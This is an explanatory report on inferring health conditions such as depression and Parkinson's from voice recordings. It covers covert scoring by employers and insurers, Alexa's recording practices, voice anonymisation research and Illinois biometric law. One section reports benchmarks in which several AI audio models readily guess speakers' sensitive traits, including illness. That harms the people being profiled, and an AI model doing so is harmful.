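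Hart points out that employers or insurers could use the published models without the safeguards required in healthcare, and that little can now prevent it. The depression model runs on an ordinary laptop and works on new recordings without retraining, so a covert user would not need a large budget or a research team. The scores would, however, be no more accurate than Kintsugi's own.

Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed record of training and testing that regulators expect. The missing records would hold back a company seeking FDA clearance for a product based on the model, but not an employer with no plans to show it to a regulator. Cummins expects companies to use the model as a starting point and add their own data.

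Health insurers are unusually well placed to test and improve a model that infers depression from voice because, unlike employers, they have both recorded calls and claims for antidepressants and therapy. They could do this without asking members any questions. But members with depression who have never sought treatment would count as healthy in those records, so the model would learn to recognise people in treatment better than people with depression in general.

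FDA clearance has done little to prevent covert use. It matters to companies that market software as a medical device, and Innolitics complains that many avoid it by calling their products "general wellness" tools or adding a disclaimer. In 2022 Liu told Axios that Sonde's product was an early warning system and "not a diagnostic device". Kintsugi tried to meet the stricter standard for medical devices and went out of business.

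Chang told Hart that misuse is "less of a concern in practice than it might appear in theory", because the organisations with most to gain from it face the highest barriers to using the software. Chang thinks the more realistic risk is that too few people will use it. Budapest Bank, however, had lawyers, auditors and regulators to answer to, just as a large insurer does. Small firms such as recruitment agencies have far less oversight and can download the same files.

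### What still holds back covert use

Poor sound quality is one remaining obstacle. Ordinary phone lines remove the higher frequencies, and Parkinson's detection was much less accurate over them. Phone systems also adjust the volume automatically, which distorts loudness, one of the better indicators of depression. Slow speech and long pauses can still be detected on a poor line. Calls through apps usually carry a wider range of sound, and recorded interviews avoid the phone network.

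Separating the speakers is also difficult, and errors in this step affected the Highmark results. This is becoming easier because many call centers record the agent and the customer on separate tracks, and when an AI agent conducts the call, the company already has its own side of the conversation. Short calls may still contain too little speech to score.

Legal risk probably deters large companies most, and it varies by country and by the kind of inference. Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank for emotion analysis, and a secret health score would be harder to defend. But a fine only deters a company that expects to be caught, and the regulator took more than three years to find out what the bank was doing.

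Covert scoring also requires some people to connect the software to the recordings and others to act on the results, and any of them could tell a journalist, a regulator or the people being scored. At Budapest Bank, employees worked from the anger rankings for years, and the known accounts mention no whistleblower. The employees may have regarded phoning unhappy customers as good service. Staff might react differently to a column headed "depression", but most would never see the score if the software used it only to reorder a list.

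For many companies, the main reason not to infer health from voice may be that they already have better information. An insurer can see its members' prescriptions, hospital visits and diagnoses, which are all more reliable than a voice score. A retailer can learn about an illness from what someone buys. Voice is more useful to a company meeting someone for the first time, such as a life insurer taking an application by phone or an employer interviewing a stranger.

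## Smart speakers, phones and voice assistants

The company behind a voice assistant may hear the same person every day for years, through an account that also holds their purchase history, whereas an employer may hear an applicant only once. Amazon, which makes the Alexa assistant and the Echo speakers it runs on, has published two sets of answers about what it records and how long it keeps the recordings.

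### What an Echo records

By default, an Echo listens only for its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Computer". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device stores and sends nothing until it detects that word or someone presses its button. It then shows a light and streams audio to Amazon's servers, starting a fraction of a second before the wake word and stopping when Alexa determines that the exchange is over. The servers transcribe the speech, so Amazon has both the audio and the text.

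The device sometimes mistakes another sound for the wake word. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* calls this a "false wake" and gives the name "Alex" as an example. The servers check for the wake word again with more powerful software and end the stream if they don't find it. This shortens the recording, but customers may still find audio from false wakes in their Alexa history.

False wakes are probably a small share of the recordings Amazon receives, but they can capture conversation, which is closer than a command to the speech that health software works best on. They can also capture visitors, who have no account and have not agreed to any terms. Software that attributed every recording to the account holder might count a guest's cough as the account holder's.

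Recordings are also becoming more like conversation. Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newer, chatbot-like version. This mode lets people keep talking without repeating the wake word. Customers can also set some Echos to listen for smoke alarms or breaking glass. A device could listen for coughs in the same way, though there is no sign that Echos do. Removing the words from such always-on audio would not make it anonymous. Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues could still infer age, gender and ethnicity after masking the speech (*FeatureSense*, 2025).

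### What Amazon keeps

Alexa saves recordings by default. Amazon's vice president of public policy, Brian Huseman, told a US senator that the company keeps them until the customer deletes them (TechRadar, *Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes*). Customers can now choose a shorter retention period.

| Choice | Sound recordings | Text transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the settings | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
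| Automatic deletion | 3 or 18 months after the last request in a chat | The same |
| Don't save recordings | Deleted after processing | 30 days after the last exchange in a chat |
| Voice requests in the Amazon Shopping app | Deleted automatically | Until the customer deletes them |

Amazon uses recordings and transcripts to personalise its services and train its models, and staff review what it calls an "extremely small sample". Customers can restrict the use of their recordings for improving services. But if Amazon has already trained a system on someone's data, it may keep using that system after deleting the data.

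None of these choices rules out health inference, because Amazon has to process a recording before deleting it. If its software calculated a health score at that point, the score would be neither a recording nor a transcript, so the deletion periods in the table might not cover it. There is no evidence that Amazon calculates such scores. Outside developers of Alexa's add-on apps, called skills, may receive transcripts but not recordings, so an insurer that offered a skill could analyse a customer's words but not their tone.

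Until 28 March 2025, some customers could stop Amazon from receiving their recordings by having the Echo process requests itself. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* notes that this worked on only three models, in the US and in English. Amazon said it removed the option to focus on the privacy controls that customers use most and that suit AI features running in its cloud. It emailed only the people who had the setting switched on, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. The change therefore probably affected few households, but it removed the only setting that kept voice audio from leaving the home.

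Customers who choose not to save recordings also lose voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking. Losing voice ID makes it harder to follow one person's voice over time, so the setting also offers some protection against health inference. *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon* quotes a report that Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million in civil penalties in a case about its retention of children's Alexa recordings.

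In 2019, Apple and Google both said that they would not keep recordings of requests to their assistants unless users opted in, but those statements predate the chatbot-like assistants now replacing the older ones. Tom's Guide's *Amazon is removing this privacy feature from its Echo smart speakers* explains that recent iPhones and Google's Pixel phones can process more speech themselves because their chips are much more powerful than an Echo's. Processing on the phone protects the recording, but software there could still calculate a health score and send only the score.

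### Years of short commands

A single voice command is a poor basis for a diagnosis. A request to set a timer lasts a few seconds, while Kintsugi's depression model needs at least 30 seconds of speech at a time. Commands also contain few pauses and little choice of words, and much of the evidence of depression and dementia is found in pauses and word choice.

Someone who makes ten three-second requests a day produces about three hours of speech a year. After 110 days, the total would match the 55 minutes of speech that the Czech researchers used from each person's phone calls. But those researchers measured how sentences and topics followed one another, which separate short requests would not show.

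The wake word may be more useful for inferring health than the rest of the command. A customer says "Alexa" thousands of times, usually to the same microphone in the same room, so software could compare the same few sounds year after year. Few clinical studies have recordings that consistent. Such comparisons might reveal a gradual loss of loudness or blurring of consonants, both of which occur in Parkinson's disease.

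But people talk to a smart speaker from different distances and over different background noise, which changes the loudness and clarity of the recording. Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that detecting emotion in such "far-field" audio was hard. Moving the speaker to another room or replacing it could look like a sudden change in the customer's health. Even clinical studies that compared people with their own past recordings had only modest success.

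A platform would also need to know which changes in a voice indicate illness. Amazon runs a pharmacy, so it could in principle link some customers' voices to their prescriptions, much as a health insurer could link voices to claims. Nothing suggests that Amazon has done this, and health-privacy law may restrict it.

### Patents and the Halo band

Amazon has patented a way to detect illness from the voice and choose advertising to match. It applied in March 2017 and received the patent in October 2018. RPX's *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users* reproduces the claims. In one version, a smart speaker records someone's voice, detects a sore throat and an excited mood, and infers from background noise that several people are present. It sends the voice data to a server with a tag for each finding, and the server selects audio that an advertiser or other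 provider has aimed at excited people with sore throats who are with other people.

Ars Technica's *Amazon patents Alexa tech to tell if you're sick, depressed* (2018) suggested that the patented system might offer cold medicine to someone who is ill. The headline goes further than the passages the article quotes, which mention coughs, sniffles, crying and a "sad emotional state" but not depression. A cold is also much easier to detect than depression, because a listener can often hear it.

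Other companies have applied for patents on related ideas:

- Apple's application, which MacRumors' *Apple Researching Automatic Mood Assessment for Targeted Ad Delivery* (2014) described, would build a baseline of someone's mood from their app use, music and body sensors, then choose adverts according to how they differ from it. It did not depend on voice.
- IBM patented a system that would collect at least a month of audio and look for early signs of hearing loss, according to Hearing Health Matters' *US Ear Device Patents in March 2019*.
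- Meta filed an application in December 2025 for a device that would record a person's voice and surroundings all day and estimate their mood, in order to suggest workouts. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* (2026) pointed out that Meta makes its money from targeted advertising.

These patents show that engineers at several large companies have considered comparing people with their own baseline, the approach that best suits a platform with years of data. They are not evidence that the companies use it.

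Amazon did sell one product that analysed tone of voice, the Halo band, a fitness tracker launched in August 2020. Its Tone feature used the band's microphones to rate the "energy and positivity" in the wearer's voice. According to BBC Science Focus' *Amazon's new fitness tracker will be able to analyse your emotions*, Amazon presented Tone as a way for people to learn how they sounded to others, and said that a phone analysed the speech samples and then deleted them without anyone hearing them. Low energy and low positivity are close to what depression software is designed to detect, though Amazon did not sell Tone as a health test.

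Fortune (2020) named the insurer John Hancock among the launch partners for Amazon's Halo, which included the voice-analysis feature Tone. There is no evidence that John Hancock received Tone scores. A later model, the Halo View, had no microphones, but Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Halo View* noted that customers could still use Tone through their phones. Amazon ended the Halo line on 31 July 2023 and said it would delete the remaining health data. Its closing notice (2023) does not mention Tone, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the feature failed or that customers objected to it.

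### Long conversations with AI assistants

People talk to AI assistants for minutes at a time, often about their own lives. When they do this aloud, alone and close to a phone, their speech resembles Kintsugi's training data far more than a voice command does.

Words alone may reveal a good deal about a speaker's health. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026), Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues gave transcripts of 1,108 recorded primary care visits to a general-purpose language model that had not been trained for the task. It distinguished the 253 patients whose PHQ-9 scores indicated depression from the rest with an AUC of 0.774. Transcripts of both speakers worked better than either speaker's alone, partly because doctors' language grew more like that of their depressed patients. Alexa+ adapts the tone and content of its replies to the customer, so an assistant's replies might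 also contain signs of a user's depression.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested typed conversations in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. Using 240 profiles from a US health survey, they had one AI model play each person, with instructions to keep personal details private, while another acted as a chatbot. A third model then tried to reconstruct each profile from the conversation. It found evidence for 33% to 41% of each profile, and 76.5% of its first guesses were correct. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and shorter conversations were not clearly safer.

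These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary use. Every conversation was about feeling low, and two-thirds of the profiles came from people with moderate or serious distress. An AI model playing a person may also reveal things that a real person would not, although the conversations contained a similar amount of disclosure to real counselling transcripts. Someone who confides in an assistant has therefore probably given its maker better evidence of depression than their tone of voice would.

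### What AI models infer from a voice

Many AI models now process speech directly instead of working from a transcript, so a user can ask one to assess a speaker from their voice. OpenAI wrote in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o (a report on the model's safety tests) that it had trained the model to refuse questions that can't be answered from a voice, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to answer questions about accents cautiously.

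Later tests suggest that many other developers did less. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) played real recordings to 13 models, told each to act as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler", and asked about eight traits, including health. Nine of the models averaged 93% accuracy on gender. The health questions used 1,452 clips of coughs, laughs, sighs and similar sounds from people labelled healthy or ill. If the two groups were about equal in size, guessing would be right about half the time.

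| Model | Refused income questions | Refused health questions | Right on health, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 94% | 20% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 1% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 0.4% | 2% | 49% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 96% | 85% | 30% |
| MERaLiON | 0% | 0% | 50% |

No model did better than chance at inferring health, so the benchmark's warning of "significant privacy leakage" does not apply to health. A cough or a laugh is also a poor guide to what a model could infer from conversation. The refusals are more informative, because GPT-4o-Audio almost always declined to guess someone's income but usually agreed to guess whether they were ill.

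Other tests of general-purpose models on health have had mixed results. *SpeechDx* (2026) compared 12 pretrained audio models, and the best had an AUC of 0.65 for depression, with a plausible range of 0.47 to 0.82. A model built for emotion reached 0.89 to 0.98 on four tests of emotion in the same benchmark, so current software seems much better at recognising an expressed emotion than an illness. *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM* (2025) reports that Qwen2-Audio, given only written instructions, detected cognitive impairment about as well as software trained for the purpose. However, the researchers tried several wordings of the instructions, and choosing the best afterwards would overstate the model's accuracy.

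A model may also detect a sign of illness and not mention it. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions in a slurred voice, such as how to start a car and drive away. When asked directly about the voice, GPT-4o-Audio recognised the slurring 93% of the time, but it took account of it in only 3% of its ordinary replies. Gemini 3 Pro recognised it equally often and responded to it 76% of the time. The slurring was obvious and mostly synthetic, so real speech would be harder. Still, a user can't tell from an assistant's replies what it has detected. Slurred speech can mean that someone is drunk or having a stroke, so a maker might want its assistant to respond to such cues.

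The same benchmark tested whether models would infer five sensitive traits from a voice. GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7% of the time, while two open models, Mimo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, refused less than 0.3% of the time. Developers can raise refusal rates with a simple instruction. In the HearSay tests, telling models to avoid speculating about personal traits raised the average refusal rate on health questions from 15% to 44% across six models.

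An assistant's refusal to infer health from a voice protects the speaker more from a curious user than from a company. Whoever runs the model writes its instructions and can leave out the one to refuse, and a platform could send the same audio to separate health software. Combining tools can also make up for a weak audio model. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) paired audio models with text models and inferred private traits better than the other methods it tested. Accuracy remains the main obstacle to inferring health, and *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) warns that unbalanced data can lead general-purpose commercial models to give unsafe or unfair medical advice.

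### What older users understand

Health inference is a greater risk to older people because illnesses that affect speech are more common among them. Suppose 2% of a smart speaker's older users have Parkinson's disease, ten times the share in the earlier workforce example. With the same 85% sensitivity and specificity, about 10% of the software's flags would be correct, compared with 1.1% in the workforce. Most flags would still be wrong, but an insurer or advertiser would find them more useful than the workforce flags.

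In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues studied five older adults who were learning to use Alexa and had tried reporting health information through it. The researchers made cards from each person's earlier interviews and device logs, showing who might receive which information. The participants did not know who could access their data and had trouble telling Alexa's own features from other companies' apps. They expressed little worry at first, but raised more specific concerns after working through the cards. Five people can't represent older users in general. Other research reviewed in the paper found that people over 65 reported fewer privacy concerns than younger adults, perhaps because they had heard little about the risks rather than because they trusted the devices.

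Cuadra and colleagues also point to a risk within families. Anyone with the password to an Amazon account can play its saved recordings, which preserve the tone of each request and include conversations captured when the device activated by mistake. A son or daughter who set up the speaker could listen for signs of decline in a parent's voice without voice-analysis software.

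## Removing health cues from speech

A phone or an app could alter a speaker's voice before an insurer, employer or platform receives it. Software that does this already exists, and some of it removes most signs of Parkinson's disease. But engineers built nearly all of it to hide the speaker's identity, and it may leave signs of illness in the voice.

### Ways to alter a recording

Suppose someone with Parkinson's disease phones an insurer and says, quietly and with a long pause in the middle, "I'd like to change my address." The most drastic protection is to transcribe the call and delete the audio. The insurer then gets only text, which doesn't show that the voice was quiet. It usually doesn't show the pause either, because speech recognisers such as Whisper tend to leave out hesitations. But some transcription software records the time of each word, and anyone with those times can work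 out the pauses and the speaking rate.

If the insurer needs to hear a voice, a text-to-speech program can read the transcript aloud. This method, called resynthesis, replaces the caller's voice and rhythm with those of a healthy-sounding synthetic speaker.

Voice conversion changes the voice but keeps the delivery, so an insurer would hear a different person with the same long pauses. One method, kNN-VC, cuts the speech into very short slices and describes each as a list of numbers. It replaces each list with the average of the four most similar lists from recordings of another person, then turns the result back into sound. Simpler tools shift the pitch by a few semitones or change the resonances of the throat and mouth.

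A phone could also send numbers instead of sound. A neural network on the phone would produce them from the speech, and engineers would train it so that the numbers are useful for one task, such as detecting depression, but useless for another, such as guessing the speaker's sex.

### Hiding a person or hiding an illness

Meyer and Vu (2025), in *Use Cases for Voice Anonymization*, reviewed 110 papers and found that 94% aimed to remove the speaker's identity, 4% gender and 1% emotion. The 2024 round of the field's main competition also focused on identity, asking entrants to disguise the speaker while preserving the words and the emotion (*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, 2026). Because low mood and depression affect the voice in similar ways, a system that did well in that round might also preserve signs of depression.

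Researchers usually judge these tools by the equal error rate, which is the error rate of speaker-recognition software when it is set to wrongly match two different people as often as it fails to match two recordings of the same person. A rate of 0% means perfect recognition, and 50% is no better than guessing. The equal error rate does not measure whether the speaker still sounds ill.

Hiding a speaker's identity does little to protect someone who has just given an insurer their name and member number. Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson (2026) point out in *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?* that inferring traits from a known speaker's voice still reveals information the speaker did not mean to disclose.

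A recording without a name may still be traceable if an attacker knows other facts about the speaker. In *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026) gave real, anonymised recordings made-up locations that matched UK census patterns. With one recording per speaker, an attacker could single out a speaker 38% of the time from the audio alone, about as often as by chance. This rose to 72% when the attacker also knew the speaker's small census area and household size.

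Clinical researchers often want to keep the signs of illness in speech. The voice converter in *DDSP-QbE++* (2026) aims to preserve irregular rhythm and other marks of a speech disorder. *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025) reports that combining several anonymisation methods allowed risk to be detected about as accurately as from the original speech.

*Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CASA. It uses a language model to choose among five ways of altering the voice, test the result and try again, up to seven times. It succeeds if the equal error rate is at least 20% and the accuracy of detecting the illness falls by less than three percentage points. If the speech contains names, addresses or similar details that need masking, it must also find most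 of them.

CASA succeeded on all 14 tests, which covered depression, dementia, Parkinson's and several voice disorders, while the best single method succeeded on eight. Both results depend on a lenient privacy standard, since recognition software with a 20% error rate is still right about four times in five. CASA also chose its methods using the same kind of scores used to judge success, so some of its successes may be due to luck.

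One of the 14 tests used calls to a Beijing crisis hotline. Callers had heard a message that the hotline recorded calls and that any research would analyse them anonymously. CASA's instructions to the language model excluded descriptions of a caller's psychological state from the private details to be masked. Hiding callers' identities while keeping descriptions of their distress makes sense for research on suicide prevention, but it would not help a caller who wanted to keep the distress private.

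### Parkinson's disease after anonymisation

*Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues, March 2026) compared voice conversion with resynthesis on two Spanish-language collections, PC-GITA from Colombia and NeuroVoz from Spain. Speakers in both collections said set sentences and talked freely for about half a minute. The researchers tested the altered speech with two versions of the same detector, one trained on ordinary recordings and the other on recordings altered in the same way. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, where a coin toss would score about 50.

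| Speech | Unaltered | Converted, ordinary detector | Converted, retrained detector | Resynthesised, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-GITA sentences | 79 | 54 | 76 | 53 |
| PC-GITA free talk | 80 | 55 | 74 | 49 |
| NeuroVoz sentences | 86 | 70 | 82 | 64 |
| NeuroVoz free talk | 85 | 70 | 78 | 59 |

Voice conversion made the ordinary detector less accurate, especially on PC-GITA, but retraining on converted speech recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Conversion would therefore give a caller some protection from a company using a ready-made detector, but little from one that trained its own on converted recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease.

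Franzreb and colleagues also measured what the conversion changed. It preserved the length of pauses almost entirely and average pitch partly, but mostly replaced the original speaker's tremor, breathiness and loudness with those of a healthy speaker. The remaining cues were enough for the retrained detector to identify Parkinson's, which suggests that much of the evidence of the disease lies in timing.

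Resynthesis removed far more, but the NeuroVoz scores stayed above 50. Whisper made transcription errors up to three times as often for people with Parkinson's as for healthy people, and the synthetic speech reproduced them. Whisper had transcribed two NeuroVoz sentences perfectly for every healthy speaker, so any error in those sentences indicated Parkinson's. Better speech recognition would reduce this leak.

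Resynthesis also hid identity better. For people with Parkinson's, the equal error rate was below 2% on the original speech, 10% to 25% after conversion and 30% to 59% after resynthesis. In all these tests, each detector was trained and tested on recordings from the same collection. In the audit by Jouaiti and Ma, the silent parts of NeuroVoz alone helped separate patients from healthy people, so the detectors' scores may partly reflect something other than the disease.

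### When only the words remain

Evidence of illness can remain even after the original sound is removed. Cui and colleagues tested this by synthesising new speech from the transcripts of every collection and training a new detector on it. The scores below are balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.50.

| Condition | What people said | Original | Voice converted | Resynthesised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
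| Laryngitis | The same German greeting | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Parkinson's disease | Vowels, syllables, sentences and free talk | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Depression | The same fable, read in Italian | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Depression | Interview answers in Italian | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depression | Interviews, reading and picture descriptions in Chinese | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Alzheimer's disease | Description of a picture in English | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

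The two Italian rows come from largely the same group of 118 people. Resynthesis removed all detectable signs of depression when everyone read the same fable, but none when they answered questions in their own words. The small rises after resynthesis are probably due to chance, given how much the scores varied between rounds of testing.

These interview recordings include the interviewer, whose wording might differ between patients and healthy people, and resynthesis would preserve that difference. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Kintsugi's transcript-only model detected depression about as well as its first audio-only model. Jouaiti and Ma note that depression changes people's vocabulary, sentence complexity and how they organise what they say.

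Discarding the audio protects other traits better than it protects health. In the HearSay tests, Wang and colleagues found that AI models given only transcripts did worse than chance at guessing most traits, such as a speaker's age or accent. Many of the test clips came from public lectures, which reveal less about the speaker than an interview about daily life does.

How much a transcript protects someone depends on the illness and the conversation. It would hide laryngitis and most signs of Parkinson's in a call about a change of address. It would give much less protection to a depressed applicant who spends 20 minutes answering questions about past jobs. Software could hide more by sending only the request, such as "new address" and the details. That would suit a simple command to a smart speaker, but an employer cannot judge an interview from a list of requests.

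### Hiding chosen traits

Tests of whether anonymised speech still reveals personal traits mostly concern gender, age and accent. As with Parkinson's, the results depend on whether the attacker adapts to the anonymised speech. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) trained software on ordinary speech to identify gender. It was 99% accurate on ordinary recordings but 53% accurate after an anonymiser called ASR-BN altered them.

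In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) used the same anonymiser but trained simple classifiers on its output, and recovered gender and accent almost perfectly. However, they had chosen the replacement voices by gender and accent. If a woman's voice was always replaced with another woman's, a classifier could detect her gender from the replacement alone, so the result may overstate how much information about the original speaker remained.

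VoxGuard also shows how an average can hide a serious risk. Two attacks on speaker identity had nearly the same equal error rate, 36% and 35%. But when the researchers allowed only one false match in 10,000, the first attack found 0.2% of the true matches and the second found 19%. VoxGuard did not test health traits, but a filter that reduced a depression detector's average accuracy could similarly leave the most obvious cases detectable, and an insurer could act on those with the most confidence.

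Hiding chosen traits is easier if engineers build the goal into training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfoShield*, did this with the Italian interviews. Their network turns speech into a set of numbers, Z, and learns by minimising

loss = depression errors + β × size of Z + γ × I(Z; s)

The second term limits the total information the numbers carry. In the third, s is the transcript and I is mutual information, the drop in uncertainty that Bäckström calls a leak. Wu and colleagues reasoned that removing information about the words would also remove related cues to age and gender.

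| Method | Gender guessed correctly | Age group guessed correctly | Depression F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sound features | 92.6% | 55.7% | Not reported |
| Network with no privacy training | 77.8% | 43.9% | 0.834 |
| InfoShield | 55.5% | 30.3% | 0.784 |

Guessing among the three age groups would be right about a third of the time. Much of the protection came simply from using a compact set of numbers, since the network without privacy training already lowered both figures. Results also varied widely between rounds of testing, by about 17 percentage points for gender.

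InfoShield keeps the depression signal and hides as much else as it can, which is the reverse of what someone facing covert screening needs. Wu and colleagues mention that patients fear employers or insurers inferring their gender, age or social class, but the system would still give an employer the depression score. Engineers could reverse the goals, hiding depression and preserving the words, but the words would still contain some evidence of depression.

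*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed* found that the depression features in current speech models are closely tied to the speaker's identity. Removing one may therefore damage the other, though the results for Parkinson's show that much of the other can survive.

### Who would use a filter

Meyer and Vu identify three places where software could alter a recording: on the speaker's device, at the service that carries the recording, or at the recipient's end. The speaker may want to remove everything the task doesn't require, while the recipient may want to keep the recording useful for other purposes. An insurer that hopes to score its calls therefore has the least reason to filter them, and if it filters them only after they arrive, it could already have analysed the originals.

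Speakers have had their own tools for years. *VoiceMask* (2017) describes an Android app that disguises the voice and replaces sensitive words before sending speech to a company's servers. *Before the Mic* (2026) describes a physical attachment that alters the sound before it reaches the microphone, so the speaker does not have to trust the recording device. Both are meant to prevent the speaker from being recognized, and the app is also meant to prevent profiling based on what people say.

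Using such a tool can put the speaker at a social disadvantage. In *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025), listeners rated the quality of altered recordings about 30 percentage points lower than the originals. A job applicant might be rejected for sounding distorted. Of the 145 people Meyer and Vu surveyed, 18% suggested anonymising calls to customer service, but 9% did not want their voice altered, because they distrusted the technology or would find it confusing.

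Device makers could build in a filter so that customers don't have to install one. Chhaglani and colleagues propose that smart speakers and phones extract a small set of sound measurements and withhold the raw audio from apps and servers. They suggest that manufacturers with advertising businesses could use this to win customers' trust. But their system is meant to hide age, gender and ethnicity, and one of its intended uses is detecting coughs, so it would let a sign of illness through by design.

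Hospitals and universities have the clearest reason to anonymise speech, because it lets them share recordings that privacy rules might keep private. The shared recordings could also make covert detectors easier to build. When Franzreb and colleagues trained a detector on anonymised sentences and tested it on ordinary ones, it scored 78 on PC-GITA and 81 on NeuroVoz, close to the scores of detectors trained on unaltered speech. It scored only 64 and 56 on free talk, which is closer to a phone call.

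## Biometric, emotion-recognition and recording-consent law

Filters leave much of the evidence of illness in a recording, and a company that wants to score its calls has little reason to use them. Speakers therefore depend heavily on the law for protection. Biometric statutes protect features that can identify a person, the EU's AI Act restricts software that infers emotions, and wiretap and lie-detector statutes restrict recording and a few kinds of analysis. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for other problems, and they apply awkwardly to secret health scores.

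### What counts as a voiceprint in Illinois

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) is the US biometric statute that companies fear most, because people can sue under it without waiting for a regulator. Before a private company collects a "biometric identifier", it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

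Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (*740 ILCS 14/10*) counts voiceprints as biometric identifiers, alongside fingerprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, but doesn't define "voiceprint". It also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on an identifier and used to identify someone. A depression score of 12 could belong to thousands of callers, so the score alone is neither an identifier nor biometric information. A lawsuit under the Act would have to show that the software made a voiceprint while calculating the score.

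Two processing steps could each create a voiceprint. Diarization software often separates speakers by computing a numerical template of each voice and grouping similar ones. The health model then converts the speech into an embedding, which may also be distinctive. Some depression models can recognise speakers from their training data. The Act regulates collection as well as storage, so deleting the template a second later might not protect the company.

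Whether the Act covers such numbers depends on whether they could identify someone. Facebook once compared the faces in uploaded photos with those of its users, so it computed numbers for non-users' faces too. Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* describes *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Meta. The court found that the Act did not cover the non-users' numbers because they could not identify anyone.

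*Delgado v. Meta* applies that test to voices. An Illinois user alleges that Meta took her voiceprint when she used audio functions on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. In June 2026, a federal judge in California refused to end the case (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*). Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* quotes the ruling's central point, that "BIPA applies if it could" identify her. Meta could link recordings to accounts and had software that matched people by probability. That was enough to send the dispute towards trial, even though the user had never formally enrolled her voice.

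Meta has not lost the case, and companies that score health from voice would probably use one of its arguments. In an earlier order in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge summarised Meta's position that the Act does not cover technology that could "create" new data from a recording, even if the new data could identify someone. Without such a limit, almost any company with recorded calls might be liable, since software can make a voiceprint from nearly any clear recording. The judge declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. In July 2026 the judge denied Meta permission for an immediate appeal, finding that *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

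Other rulings help people whose voices a company analysed for purposes other than identification. Troutman Pepper Locke describes a suit against Maverick Transportation in which a federal court in Illinois held that a plaintiff need not allege that the company used the data to identify anyone. In a case against McDonald's, whose opinion FindLaw published, a customer alleged that the automated ordering system not only transcribed speech but also measured features such as pitch and volume, which software that screens for depression also measures. The court allowed the claim about collection to proceed. Both courts ruled at an early stage and took the plaintiff's allegations as true.

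Suits over meeting software may settle more of the question, because these products separate speakers much as health software must:

- National Law Review's *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note-Takers* (2026) describes a complaint that Fireflies.AI's "speaker recognition" made voiceprints of everyone in a meeting, including people who did not use the product.
- In May 2026 Microsoft asked a court to dismiss a similar suit over Teams, as Adlin (2026) reported in *Microsoft Says Teams Info Not 'Voiceprint' Under BIPA*. It argued that routine transcription does not identify anyone personally.
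- In August 2026 a federal judge in California let claims over biometric voice data proceed against the note-taking company Otter.ai, according to Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

An employer that scored interviews for depression would therefore have a real but uncertain defence in Illinois. The defence would be stronger if each speaker had a separate audio track, which makes diarization unnecessary, and if the software used only a few general measures such as loudness and speaking rate. Keeping an embedding next to the applicant's name would weaken it. An insurer may not need this defence, because the Illinois Act exempts financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers many insurers. The Illinois Act also excludes information captured from a patient in a healthcare setting.

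Potential damages under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) fell in 2024, when the state amended it to count repeated collection from one person by the same method as a single violation. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to cases already under way, as reported in Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. If a company negligently took voiceprints from 20 calls by each of 10,000 people, damages would be $10 million rather than the $200 million that counting each call would produce.

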